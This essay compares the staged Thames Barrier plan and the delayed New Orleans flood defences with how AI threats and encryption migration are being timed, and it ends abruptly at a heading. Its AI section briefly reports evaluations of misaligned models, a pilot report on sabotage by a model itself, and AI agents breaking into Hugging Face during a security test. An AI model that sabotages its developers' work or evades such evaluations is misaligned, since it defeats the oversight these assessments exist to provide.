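In 2012 the planners allowed 20 years, which gave a decision date of 2050. They later chose an earlier date to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction starts, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. They still expected the Barrier to be adequate until 2070. Misjudging how long a barrier takes to build by ten years does as much harm as misjudging the timing of sea-level rise by ten years, and is much easier to avoid.

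Those running the plan could have seen from the existing Thames Barrier how long such defences can take to build. Pressure to build the Barrier followed the catastrophic flood of 1953, according to The Greenwich Wire (2026). Planners settled on the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the gates came into use 29 years after the flood.

### What moved the deadlines

| Work | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 plan | Reason for the change |
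|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the downstream walls | 2040 | 2040 | None, but planning now takes 10–15 years instead of 5 |
| Raise the upstream walls | 2065 | 2050 | Higher sea-level projection, and more Barrier closures expected |
| Choose the Barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 | More time for planning and approval |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 | None |

The tide gauge at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, shows the sea rising by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The Environment Agency found that the recent rate was close to the one the planners had assumed in the original plan.

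The forecast changed when the Met Office published new projections in 2018. The Agency adopted the highest, a sea-level rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, because a flood in London would do so much damage. It also corrected its baselines, the estimates of present water levels to which it adds any future rise. Raising the baseline for spring tides, the highest of the regular tides, helped bring the upstream deadline forward. The baseline for storm tides went down, which on its own would have allowed more time downstream.

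The date for the upstream walls depends on when closures are expected to exceed the limit under the new forecast. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes a program, built by the Agency and the University of Southampton, that simulates many possible futures and counts the closures in each. It allows for storm surges, river flows, forecasting errors, and natural cycles that make high tides higher in some years than in others. Closures are more frequent when a cycle peaks, so they can exceed the limit well before the long-term trend alone would suggest. Brand and Haigh attribute the 15-year change to both these peaks and the new climate data, but do not say how much each contributed.

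Some closures are avoidable, because staff also shut the gates to reduce river flooding in west London and as a precaution when a forecast is uncertain. The Agency intends to stop closing them for smaller river floods by 2035. It also needs every forecast of a high tide to be accurate to within 20 centimetres by 2040, and may have to raise the upstream walls sooner if forecasts are less accurate than that. Both measures delay the need for a new barrier and should cost far less than building one.

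The downstream deadline stayed at 2040, so it doesn't show that planning now has to start earlier. When planning took five years, it could start as late as 2035, not counting construction time. Now that it takes 10–15 years, it has to start between 2025 and 2030, again not counting construction.

The review also found that the defences were wearing out faster than expected. The share in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, just below the target of 98%. Although the drop is small, the Barrier could wear out before sea level rise makes it inadequate.

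### Progress and money in 2025 and 2026

The Environment Agency and its contractors finished the first ten-year programme of works in March 2025. The programme was worth more than £450 million and gave over 34,000 homes better protection, according to the Agency's *Thames Estuary Asset Management (TEAM) 2100 programme*. They mostly refurbished and replaced existing defences, as the first phase required. Their success is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the larger works will start on time.

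The whole plan, including a replacement for the Barrier, will cost about £16.2 billion between 2023 and 2100. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost increase since 2012 at around 50%, and attributes it to inflation, faster deterioration and a better understanding of the defences. Government grants will not cover the total. The Agency promised that by 2025 it would publish a strategy for filling the gap, but in August 2026 it was still "exploring options for funding", according to a Financial Times report summarised in Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*.

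The Dutch national Delta Programme has a similar method and similar deadlines to the Thames plan, but unlike the Thames plan, it has its own fund. The programme, for which Haasnoot and colleagues designed their monitoring framework, also works back from thresholds, and its main strategies are revised every six years. The Delta Act, in force since 2012, created the fund, which receives more than €1 billion a year, and a commissioner, who proposes the programme each year. Since 2017 Dutch law has also set safety standards that the main flood defences must meet by 2050.

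The plan also depends on many owners. The Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. In much of London, if an owner neglects a wall, an 1879 act lets the Agency do the work and charge the owner. Elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to act.

A review commissioned by the mayor of London found that only 9 of the 126 kilometres of defences west of the Barrier were high enough to last beyond 2050, according to Today in the Markets. To raise the other 117 kilometres by then, owners would have to complete nearly five kilometres a year from now. Some people inside the Agency doubt that this is feasible, Rosanes reports. If they are right, the Barrier will have to close more often, and replacing it will become more urgent.

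### The Barrier may not last until 2070

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that senior Agency officials had told ministers the Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because staff were using the gates more often than expected. A new one would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it did take 30 years, the decision to build would have to be made between 2020 and 2030 at the latest, so the deadline may already have passed. The Agency plans to start its next full revision of the plan in 2030.

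The reported cost is more than double earlier public estimates of £6–9 billion. It also exceeds the £16.2 billion the Agency had budgeted for all the works to 2100, so the plan's published total is probably far too low.

This account is second-hand, and public closure figures give it only limited support. The Barrier was approaching its 200th closure in early 2021, and Rosanes puts the total at just over 221 in 2026. That is about five closures a year between those dates, roughly the average since 1982. The officials expect 50 a year by 2035, a tenfold increase in nine years. In public, the Agency has said only that it is assessing options for upgrading or replacing the Barrier.

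But Ivan Haigh, who helped to build the closure model, had already given similar dates in 2024, all earlier than 2070. In *Before the flood*, an article reposted on e-mc2.gr, he said he was "fairly confident" that the Barrier could last until 2050 or 2060, but only if the Agency stopped closing it for river floods, improved its forecasts and raised the walls in London. If the Agency kept closing the gates for river floods, he thought the Barrier would reach the end of its life by 2030 or 2035.

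### What staging saves

Waiting to learn how far the sea will rise has a large option value compared with building at once for the worst forecast, because the forecasts vary so widely. A study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projected that the sea around Britain would rise 0.4–0.6 metres by 2100 and 1.2–1.8 metres by 2300, according to Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026). In the study's "reasonable worst-case scenario", in which ice sheets become unstable, the sea rises by more than 15 metres by 2300. No government would build for 15 metres today, and a barrier designed for one or two metres would be of little use if the sea rose by 15.

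Waiting also saves money even if nobody learns anything in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3% a year, £20 billion spent in 2070 is equivalent to about £5.4 billion today, so the delay saves nearly £15 billion compared with paying for the same barrier now. Discounting also favours waiting to add the locks and second gates that London may need by 2120. Even if adding them then cost four times as much as including them in 2070, the two options would be about equally expensive in today's money.

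These savings shrink if the barrier is late. Finishing it in 2060 instead of 2070 would add about £1.9 billion to its cost in today's money, at the same discount rate. A flood in the 2060s that destroyed a tenth of the £321 billion of homes would be equivalent to losing about £10 billion today. The earlier barrier would then pay for itself if it had about an 18% chance of preventing such a flood over the decade, or 2% a year.

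That threshold is 20 times the current standard of 1 in 1,000, so the case for finishing early is weaker than it first appears if only property is counted. But the calculation leaves out deaths, the Underground, offices and damage to the national economy, and including them could lower the threshold substantially. If an old barrier sometimes failed to close, the probability of a flood could also rise much faster than it would from sea-level rise alone.

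The amount at risk also grows during the wait. Between 2009 and 2021, the population in the plan's area rose by 14% and the value of homes there rose by 61%. An economic case for deferral that treats potential flood losses as constant will favour waiting too long.

The Agency also saves money by protecting some areas less than others. In the outer estuary marshes, it intends to keep most walls at their present height and accept more flooding, because few properties are at risk there. It makes exceptions for walls that protect major roads and railways.

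### Seeing the trigger in time

A trigger based on closures could easily come too late. The ten-year review found no statistically significant increase in closures up to 2020, and only three years with more than ten closures. This is partly because few tides now reach the level at which staff close the gates, so a few centimetres of sea level rise add few closures. Once ordinary spring tides start to reach that level, each further centimetre will add many more. If officials waited for a clear upward trend before ordering a new barrier, they would probably have much less than 30 years left.

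The tide gauge gives an earlier signal, but it cannot yet show which forecast is right, because the rate of sea level rise up to 2018 was consistent with both the original plan and the highest of the new projections. At a constant 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea would rise about 40 centimetres between 1990 and 2100, roughly a third of the 1.15 metres that the Agency is planning for. The rest depends on an acceleration that has mostly not happened yet.

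The Agency deals with this by acting on forecasts instead of waiting for the sea to reach a trigger level, and by assuming the highest projection. This gives up some of the benefit of delaying work, because if the sea rises by only half a metre by 2100, owners will have raised many walls decades before they needed to. Acting early still seems reasonable for London, since a wall built early is still useful later. It would be less reasonable for defences that expire, such as vaccines and antivirals.

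### Land for a barrier that nobody has chosen

Because the Environment Agency has not chosen an option, it has to secure land for all of them. It wants the land for a new barrier by 2050. In December 2025 it published maps of two areas of interest, 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach. It may also need four large areas of marsh for storing floodwater. Demand for land along the estuary is very high, and keeping every option open limits other uses of the land even if nobody ever builds a barrier there. The Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* sets a deadline of 2030 for a plan of how, when and where to secure the land. In the meantime, councils and developers are supposed to keep it available for the defences while finding other uses for it.

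The 2050 deadline for securing the land is 20 years before a new barrier has to open in 2070. If London needs the barrier between 2050 and 2060 instead, keeping the same interval would mean securing the land between 2030 and 2040. For a barrier needed in 2050, the Agency would have to secure the land in 2030, the same year it was due to finish planning how to acquire it.

Planners could reduce the problem by dropping some options early. If four of them are nearly equal in costs and benefits, choosing the second best would make little difference, and planners could release the land at the rejected sites. Waiting until 2040 is worthwhile only if they expect to learn something that separates the options. They might learn whether forecasts have become reliable enough for flood storage, which would not work with the Agency's current ones. It is less clear what they would learn by 2040 about Long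 Reach and Gravesend Reach that they could not learn from a few years of site surveys. The Agency will review all the options by 2030 and may discard some then.

### The decision still to come

So far the plan has required repairs and changes of date. Bringing a deadline forward from 2050 to 2040 was fairly easy in 2023 because it committed nobody to paying for a barrier. It will be harder to spend £20 billion while the existing gates still work, and to persuade hundreds of landowners to pay for higher walls before water comes over the old ones. Flood works can be delayed for decades, as they were in New Orleans. The Dutch have not faced a similar test either, since they have yet to decide what will replace the Maeslant storm barrier near Rotterdam.

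London built its first barrier only after a disaster had shown the need for one. If the Barrier has to be replaced by 2060, ministers will have to commit to a new one by 2030, perhaps without a recent flood to justify it and with the gates still closing only a few times a year.

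## Investigations of the unfinished New Orleans flood defences

Unlike London, New Orleans had a recent flood to motivate the work, but it still did not finish its defences. Hurricane Betsy flooded parts of the city in September 1965. That year Congress authorised a system of levees (earth banks), floodwalls and gates, which the US Army Corps of Engineers expected to complete in 1978. The system was still incomplete on 29 August 2005, when Hurricane Katrina struck and about 85% of the metropolitan area flooded. The storm left more than 1,600 people dead or missing across the Gulf Coast.

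Most of the water that filled the city centre came through floodwalls that the Corps had already finished, though the delay did make the flooding worse east of the city.

### From 1978 to 2015

New Orleans lies between the Mississippi River and Lake Pontchartrain, which connects to the Gulf of Mexico. A hurricane can push Gulf water into the lake and over its southern shore into the city. *Army Corps of Engineers* (Mittal, 2005), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes two plans the Corps considered to prevent this. The barrier plan put gates across the channels into the lake, so the levees along the shore needed to be 9.3 to 13.5 feet high. The high-level plan had no gates and needed levees of 16 to 18.5 feet. The Corps chose the barriers because it thought they would be cheaper and quicker to build.

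The US Army Corps of Engineers designed the flood defences for the most severe storm it considered reasonably typical of the region, roughly a fast-moving Category 3 hurricane. It expected such a storm once in 200 to 300 years. At that rate, there was a 9–13% chance of at least one in the 27 years between the planned completion date and Katrina.

| Date of estimate | Expected completion | Estimated cost | Share finished |
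|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 1978 | $85 million | None |
| 1981 | 2008 | $757 million, without the work on the city's drainage canals | About 50% |
| May 2005 | 2015 | $738 million | 60–90%, depending on the area |

Inflation caused much of the cost increase. The schedule slipped mostly in the early years. By 1981 the expected completion date had slipped by 30 years, and over the next 24 years it slipped by only seven more.

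### Which walls failed, and how

After the flood, the Corps set up a federal task force, IPET, to study how the defences had performed. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, investigated separately and published its findings in *Investigation of the Performance of the New Orleans Flood Protection Systems* (Seed, Bea and colleagues, 2006).

Both teams found that some walls had failed before the water reached the top. Three canals carry rainwater from the city to Lake Pontchartrain. The storm raised the lake and pushed water back up them. The walls broke in one place on the 17th Street Canal and in two on the London Avenue Canal. According to Seed and colleagues, the water was well below the level the walls were designed for. At two of the breaches, the soft soil under the bank gave way. At the third, water seeped beneath the steel sheets that anchored the wall and washed the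 bank out from below. About 80% of the water in the city centre came through these three breaches, and it kept flowing in for three days.

On the eastern side, water did go over the top. An 11-mile levee protected St Bernard Parish (parishes are Louisiana's counties) from Lake Borgne, which is open to the Gulf. The Corps was building the levee in stages and had long asked for money for the last stage. Large parts of the levee were several feet too low, and the Corps had built much of it from sand and shell dredged from a shipping channel next to it. The levee washed away, and the parish filled to about 12 feet above sea level. Seed and colleagues think some water would have come over a finished levee of compacted clay, but without causing a catastrophe, because the swamp behind the levee should have absorbed most of the water.

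The causes are less clear along the Inner Harbor Navigation Canal, where two large breaches flooded the Ninth Ward. IPET attributed most breaches in the system to overtopping, but found that one on this canal began before the water reached the top of the wall. Seed and colleagues say that water went over the walls at both Ninth Ward breaches but that seepage underneath was the main cause, in which case higher walls alone would not have protected the neighbourhood.

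### Damage from delay and damage from design

The table follows the Berkeley-led team's account of the main failures. The last column is a judgement based on that account.

| Place | What happened | Would finishing on time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| 17th Street and London Avenue canals | Finished walls collapsed with the water below their tops | No |
| Orleans Canal | Water ran through a 300-foot stretch where nobody had built the floodwall | Yes, but the damage was local |
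| Lake Borgne levee, St Bernard Parish | Water went over a levee that was too low and washed it away | Partly, since the levee would still have been sand and shell |
| South-east corner of New Orleans East | Water went over a levee of similar material and washed it away | Probably not much |
| Inner Harbor Navigation Canal, beside the Ninth Ward | Water went over the walls and seeped beneath them | Probably not |

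In May 2005 the federal government still owed about $70 million of its share. Direct flood damage in greater New Orleans came to nearly $28 billion, 400 times as much. That ratio is a poor measure of what the delay cost, because the $70 million would mostly have paid for more work on the same design, such as enlarging levees and replacing bridges, and would not have strengthened the canal walls.

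The Corps had deliberately made those walls cheaper. In the 1980s its engineers thought their rules on how deep to drive the steel sheets were too cautious, because a storm surge lasts only a short time. They ran a field test in poor soil and in 1989 issued new guidance that allowed shorter sheets. This history comes from *Decision-Making Chronology for the Lake Pontchartrain & Vicinity Hurricane Protection Project* (Woolley and Shabman, 2008), which the Corps commissioned from two outside experts on water policy. The study found no sign that anyone thought the change would make the walls less reliable, or that anyone had fully assessed what would happen when the Corps combined shorter sheets with many more miles of exposed wall.

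The effects of delay and design are therefore harder to separate than the table suggests. If the Corps had finished in 1978, the defences would have predated the 1989 guidance, but the city might not have been safer, because the original plan relied on the old canal levees, which the Corps later judged too low and too unstable.

### The lawsuit, the canal gates and the budget

In 1975 a local environmental group challenged the Corps's study of how the barriers would affect the lake. A federal court agreed that the study was inadequate and in December 1977 stopped work on the barriers. Three months later the court let the rest of the project go ahead, but some lakefront levees and the canals had to wait because their design depended on whether the barriers would be built. In 1985 the Corps abandoned the barriers and switched to higher levees.

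The lawsuit probably set those parts of the project back several years, but it can't explain most of the delay. When the court ruled, the whole project was supposed to be finished within about a year, yet in 1981 it was only half done. Poor foundations and disputes over land had already slowed it. People worried about shipping and about flooding on the lake's north shore also opposed the barriers. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting New Orleans* attributes the switch to project economics and local preferences as well as the lawsuit.

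The barriers might have kept the canal walls standing by holding some of the surge out of the lake. In November 2005 the Corps told GAO it was too early to say whether the switch had affected the breaches. The barriers could not have helped St Bernard Parish, because the levee that failed there faced Lake Borgne, which would have been on the Gulf side of the barriers.

A second dispute was about the canals. The Corps wanted gates at their mouths that would close in a storm. The Orleans Levee District, the local agency that shared the cost, wanted higher walls along the canals instead, because the city pumps rainwater into them and closed gates would have stopped it from draining. Cost was also a factor, since local agencies would have had to pay 30% of the cost of the gates and the full cost of any canal walls needed for drainage. In 1992 Congress ordered the Corps to build the walls, with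 the federal government paying 70% of the cost.

Seed and colleagues blamed the missing gates on "dysfunctional interaction" between two local agencies. According to *Major levee failure investigations after Hurricane Katrina*, a page by the campaign group levees.org, two of the team's leaders retracted this criticism in 2015. They were probably right to, because Woolley and Shabman found nothing in the records to suggest that either the Corps or the levee district thought walls were riskier than gates. The district asked for walls, and the ones the Corps designed were too weak.

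Annual funding better explains the last few years of delay. Federal money for the project fell from $15–20 million a year in the mid-1990s to $5–7 million in the three years before Katrina. At that rate, the remaining $70 million would have taken 10 to 14 years to arrive. The Corps said it could have spent $20 million in 2006 alone, a pace that would have used up the $70 million in three and a half years. Local agencies also struggled to raise their 30% share as costs grew, which made them reluctant to request anything that would raise costs further.

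### Lower walls and stronger storms

The walls were also lower than the Corps had intended. Suppose a design calls for a wall 14 feet above sea level. Surveyors measure up from a benchmark, a marker whose height is on record. If the marker has sunk half a foot since its height was recorded, the wall will be half a foot too low. If the recorded heights also start from a zero that is a foot below actual sea level, the top of the wall will be only 12.5 feet above sea level.

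Both errors occurred in New Orleans. The Corps measured heights from a national reference level set in 1929 and assumed that this matched the local sea level. A 1993 pilot study found that the sea had risen about a foot relative to that reference level. In the early 1980s the national survey agency published new heights for benchmarks that had sunk over the previous 20 years. In 1985 the Corps's New Orleans office decided to keep using the old heights, arguing that new sections would otherwise be higher than finished ones, which it could not afford to raise.

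This argument has some merit, because a ring of levees protects people only as well as its lowest section. But it was also a reason to report that the whole ring was too low. Instead, the office's annual budget papers described the works in and around St Bernard Parish as 98% complete in 1994 and again in 2005. Both figures were based on the 1960s design heights, with no allowance for sinking ground or faulty benchmarks.

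Hurricane Camille, which passed close to the city in 1969, was stronger than the worst storm the Corps had thought possible in 1962. In 1979 the National Weather Service revised its estimates to allow for more severe storms. The Corps had raised its designs by one to two feet after Betsy, before construction began, but it did not update them for new storm data after 1968. By then a change would have meant rebuilding finished walls.

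By the early 1990s the New Orleans office knew in general terms that the project would not provide the protection Congress had authorised. The 1993 pilot study found that the revised storm would raise the surge by one to two feet on some tracks under one set of assumptions, but would make little difference under another. The office decided to improve its computer model before proposing any changes, and worked on the model from 1995 to 2004.

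### Drift

Waiting for a better model was defensible, since the first results were ambiguous and higher walls would have been expensive. But nobody had decided in advance which result would lead to higher walls, or how long the modelling could continue. Woolley and Shabman found that the Corps had no process that required, or paid for, regular checks on whether an unfinished project would still work as intended. By contrast, the managers of the Thames plan review ten indicators every five years.

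The delays in New Orleans are better described as drift than as staging. In drift, a defence arrives later and protects less than planned without anyone deciding that it should. The Corps built the Lake Borgne levee in stages, but the start of the last stage depended on the annual budget, not on anything the Corps had learned about the threat. Meanwhile, people lived behind a levee that was too low. Organisations that postponed Y2K repairs knew when they had to finish, whereas a hurricane could strike New Orleans in any season.

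The decision on whether to build stronger defences also drifted. In 2002 the Corps completed a preliminary study of better hurricane protection for the Louisiana coast. A full study would have taken at least five years and cost about $8 million. In March 2005 the Corps set aside $79,000 to plan it, and the president's next budget included nothing for it. A House of Representatives committee, quoted by the Berkeley-led Independent Levee Investigation Team (2006), concluded that apparently no federal, state or local body had overseen the whole system.

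Woolley and Shabman doubt that an earlier warning from the New Orleans office would have produced higher walls by 2005, given how long approval, funding and construction took. They also question whether the project would have prevented much of the flooding even if it had been built and maintained as first intended. But they point out that the city could have used the warning in other ways, such as planning evacuations, limiting building in low areas or protecting critical facilities, none of which required a perfect surge model.

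IPET finished its work in June 2009. It estimated that, compared with conditions during Katrina, the improved defences would reduce the probability of deaths from flooding by 97% and direct property damage by 93%, according to ENR's *Katrina Disaster, Risk Study Ends Monumental Work*. The estimate assumes the city's pumps work at half their rated capacity or better. It presumably also depends on continuing to raise the levees as they settle, which the Corps lacked the money to do before the storm.

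### Delays that nobody investigates

To limit hindsight, Woolley and Shabman arranged the project's documents by date and tried to describe each decision in terms of what people knew at the time. But they chose which decisions to study partly by reading the investigations of the breaches. They wrote a detailed history of the decision about the length of the steel sheets because the canal walls fell down, and they probably would not have written one for an equally doubtful decision about a wall that survived.

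The least finished part of the project was in St Charles Parish, where the work was 60% complete and the levees still had gaps. Seed and colleagues do not include it among the main failures they describe, whereas Orleans Parish, where the work was 90% complete, flooded disastrously. But St Charles Parish is west of New Orleans and the centre of the storm passed just east of the city, so the parish's levees were tested less severely, and the comparison doesn't show that the gaps were safe.

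Walls that survived may also have been badly designed. Seed and colleagues think other sections were close to failing when the three canal breaches lowered the water and reduced the pressure on them. Otherwise, more walls might have collapsed, and investigators would have had more faulty decisions to explain.

The New Orleans investigations show in detail how drift can leave a city exposed, but a government deciding how much to spend on preventing drift also needs to know how often it ends in disaster and how often it does no harm. To find out, researchers would have to follow every flood project that Congress authorised in, say, the 1960s, including those that no great storm has tested. Some of those were probably as late and as low as the New Orleans defences.

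## Observations of AI threats and the limits of the historical lessons

Hackers can search a company's computers for the weakest one, which a hurricane can't do with a city's floodwalls. AI systems already help people break into computers, and governments worry that these systems could help someone make a biological weapon. AI has also begun to find mathematical weaknesses in encryption, which protects most of what people send over the internet.

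The table puts the five questions to these threats. The answers are judgements, and some are quite uncertain.

| Question | Automated cyberattack | Help with biological weapons | Broken encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people know the date? | No, though attacks have already begun | No | No, but officials have set deadlines |
| Is warning time longer than lead time? | Probably not where equipment is old | Nobody knows | Not for data that thieves have already copied |
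| Does later defence get cheaper? | Yes, but so do attacks | Probably for filters on AI models | For software, yes, but not for equipment that owners must replace |
| Can anyone undo the harm? | Sometimes, from backups | No | Not once a secret is out |
| Does the next stage have money and an owner? | Each organisation has to pay for its own | The AI company owns it, and also profits from releasing the model | US agencies have named owners but got no new money |

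### How fast AI capability is growing

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, time horizons grow about threefold in six months, roughly the time manufacturers took to make the 2009 flu vaccine, and a hundredfold in two years.

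The time horizon measures a model's capability, not the danger it poses. Besides a capable model, a hacker needs a target with a weakness, and someone making a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill. Danger could also rise while the horizon barely changes, if a model supplies the one piece of advice an attacker was missing.

Even so, the growth rate can be used to work out how early a defence has to start. Suppose a company believes that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours, and that its safeguards take six months to build. Working back from the threshold, as the Thames planners do, the company has to start when the horizon is about 32 hours. If the safeguards take two years, it has to start when the horizon is one hour and the model can do very little.

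The company must also allow for measurement error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A cautious company with a six-month lead time would therefore start preparing at a measured horizon of about 14 hours instead of 32, roughly four months sooner.

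The same proportional increase in the time horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly the same difficulty for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a reason not to extrapolate from the earliest part of the trend, but it matters less now that the best models are well past 30 minutes.

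The most sceptical reading is *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work their models actually do. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that gap amounts to about a year and a half. That would be valuable extra time to prepare, and Naam finds that the gap is growing, so performance on real work may be improving more slowly than performance on benchmarks. But many attackers don't need an 80% success rate, because a hacker whose AI fails nine times in ten can often run it again.

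### Warning signs that are hard to read

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may settle on measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

The council with its sea wall had the same problem, but it had a tide gauge that anyone could read. AI companies, by contrast, run most of the tests on their own strongest models. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models could not yet do enough damage. METR was not confident that Anthropic's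 methods would detect a higher risk.

That reassurance is weak because it will not hold as the models improve. It also resembles the wall heights in New Orleans, which engineers could measure carefully and still get wrong because the elevation benchmarks were faulty.

Better access for outsiders solves only part of the problem. In November METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help competitors move faster. That concern is fair, and sharing such information could make the wider problem worse, but the removal leaves readers unable to check the conclusions. Much of the removed evidence also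 had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Public warnings about cyberattacks have been easier to understand but not much easier to act on. In June 2026 a body representing the Five Eyes intelligence alliance said the timeline was "not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

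These warnings may well be right, though some of the signatories sell security products. But "months" is too vague to serve as a trigger, and a hospital manager can't tell from either statement what to watch for or which repair to do first. Even a clear sign does not guarantee a quick response. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

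Raso and colleagues concluded that if an indicator is poor, planners may do better to build something robust from the start. For cyberattacks, that would mean backups, faster repairs and a list of what an organisation owns, which are useful whichever AI model an attacker has. The equivalent for biological weapons is harder to identify, because a filter on one company's model doesn't prevent misuse of another's.

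### Safety frameworks as staged defences

Several AI companies have written policies that work like the council's trigger. The company names a *capability threshold* in advance, such as being able to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. It tests new models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before releasing it, or in some cases before developing it further.

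This is staging, since the company postpones the costly safeguards until a model needs them. It works only if the company can build the safeguards before the model is ready, or is willing to hold the model back until the safeguards are finished.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it had confirmed that the model needed them. Its policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for models that passed its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for earlier models but could not clearly do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the protections. They included filters against help with such weapons and tighter security to make the model harder to steal.

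Anthropic had in effect changed the trigger from "the model is dangerous" to "we cannot show that it is safe". When a test is noisy, the second trigger is better if a false alarm does little harm, and here the harm was fairly small. The filters would block some legitimate questions from biologists and add to running costs, but the company could loosen them later. It had also already done most of the work on them. A company that had to start building filters after an ambiguous test result would have been under much more pressure to decide that the model was safe.

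One successful case does not show that companies will follow the policies when doing so becomes expensive. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly against misuse by people. The report was practice for requirements that might later apply to harmful actions by the model itself, a risk they judged very low but not fully negligible. Practising the argument before it is needed is a sensible way to shorten the lead time. But a filter against dangerous questions is much easier to specify than a safeguard against a model whose aims nobody can observe directly.

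In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a more demanding threshold, the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI planned to release the model broadly soon, but to limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first. Limited access gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same help, but how much time is uncertain, because a competitor might release something similar the next week.

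The AI company that measures a threat also decides whether to act on it, and it loses money if it acts. It can also rewrite its policy on when to act. The Army Corps of Engineers had a milder conflict of interest in New Orleans when it kept using the old benchmark heights.

### Changing the world's encryption

The move to *post-quantum cryptography* is the closest current parallel to Y2K repairs. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers agree on a secret key, and the bank uses a digital signature to prove its identity. Both steps usually depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could solve them, but none exists yet. Post-quantum methods rely on other problems that should be hard for both ordinary and quantum computers.

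Spies have a reason to copy encrypted messages before a machine that can break the encryption exists, because they can keep the messages and read them later. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and for securing classified networks, said adversaries are already doing this.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for timing a switch to new encryption. The switch will be too late for some of the data if the number of years the data must stay secret, plus the number of years the switch will take, is more than the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

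Suppose a ministry's records must stay secret for 15 years, and it finishes switching to new encryption at the end of 2030. If a spy has copied the older records and can break the old encryption at the end of 2040, the spy can read five years of records that are still sensitive, those sent from 2026 to 2030. If the ministry had switched by the middle of 2027, the spy could read only a year and a half's worth. The ministry cannot now protect records that a spy has already copied.

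Unlike with Y2K, there is no single day by which the ministry has to finish. Each month of delay exposes another month of records. Waiting to fix the problem until something fails is no use, because the ministry may never learn that anyone has read the records.

Governments have responded by inventing the known date that the threat lacks. The table lists the main American deadlines.

| Who has to switch | What they have to switch | Deadline |
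|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies, under a 2022 memorandum | Sensitive systems | 2035 |
| Federal agencies, under a June 2026 order | Key agreement in the most valuable and critical systems | 31 December 2030 |
| Federal agencies, under the same order | Digital signatures in those systems | 31 December 2031 |
| Buyers of equipment for national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
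| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |

The 2022 date comes from the law firm Skadden (2026), and the two later federal dates come from the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for Google and for national security purchases.

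The order gives signatures an extra year, presumably because stealing them early is pointless. A spy can steal an encrypted message now and read it after breaking the encryption, but can't forge a signature until they can break the signature scheme.

In other ways the order resembles the later American Y2K programme. Each agency had 30 days to name someone to lead the switch and must review its inventory of important systems. NIST, the US standards agency, must run a trial on some of its own systems by the end of 2027. But the order provides no money and makes the work "subject to the availability of appropriations". New Orleans's flood defences fell behind schedule when they relied on annual budgets, and a missed encryption deadline would be less visible than a gap in a levee.

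### The discoveries of December 2026

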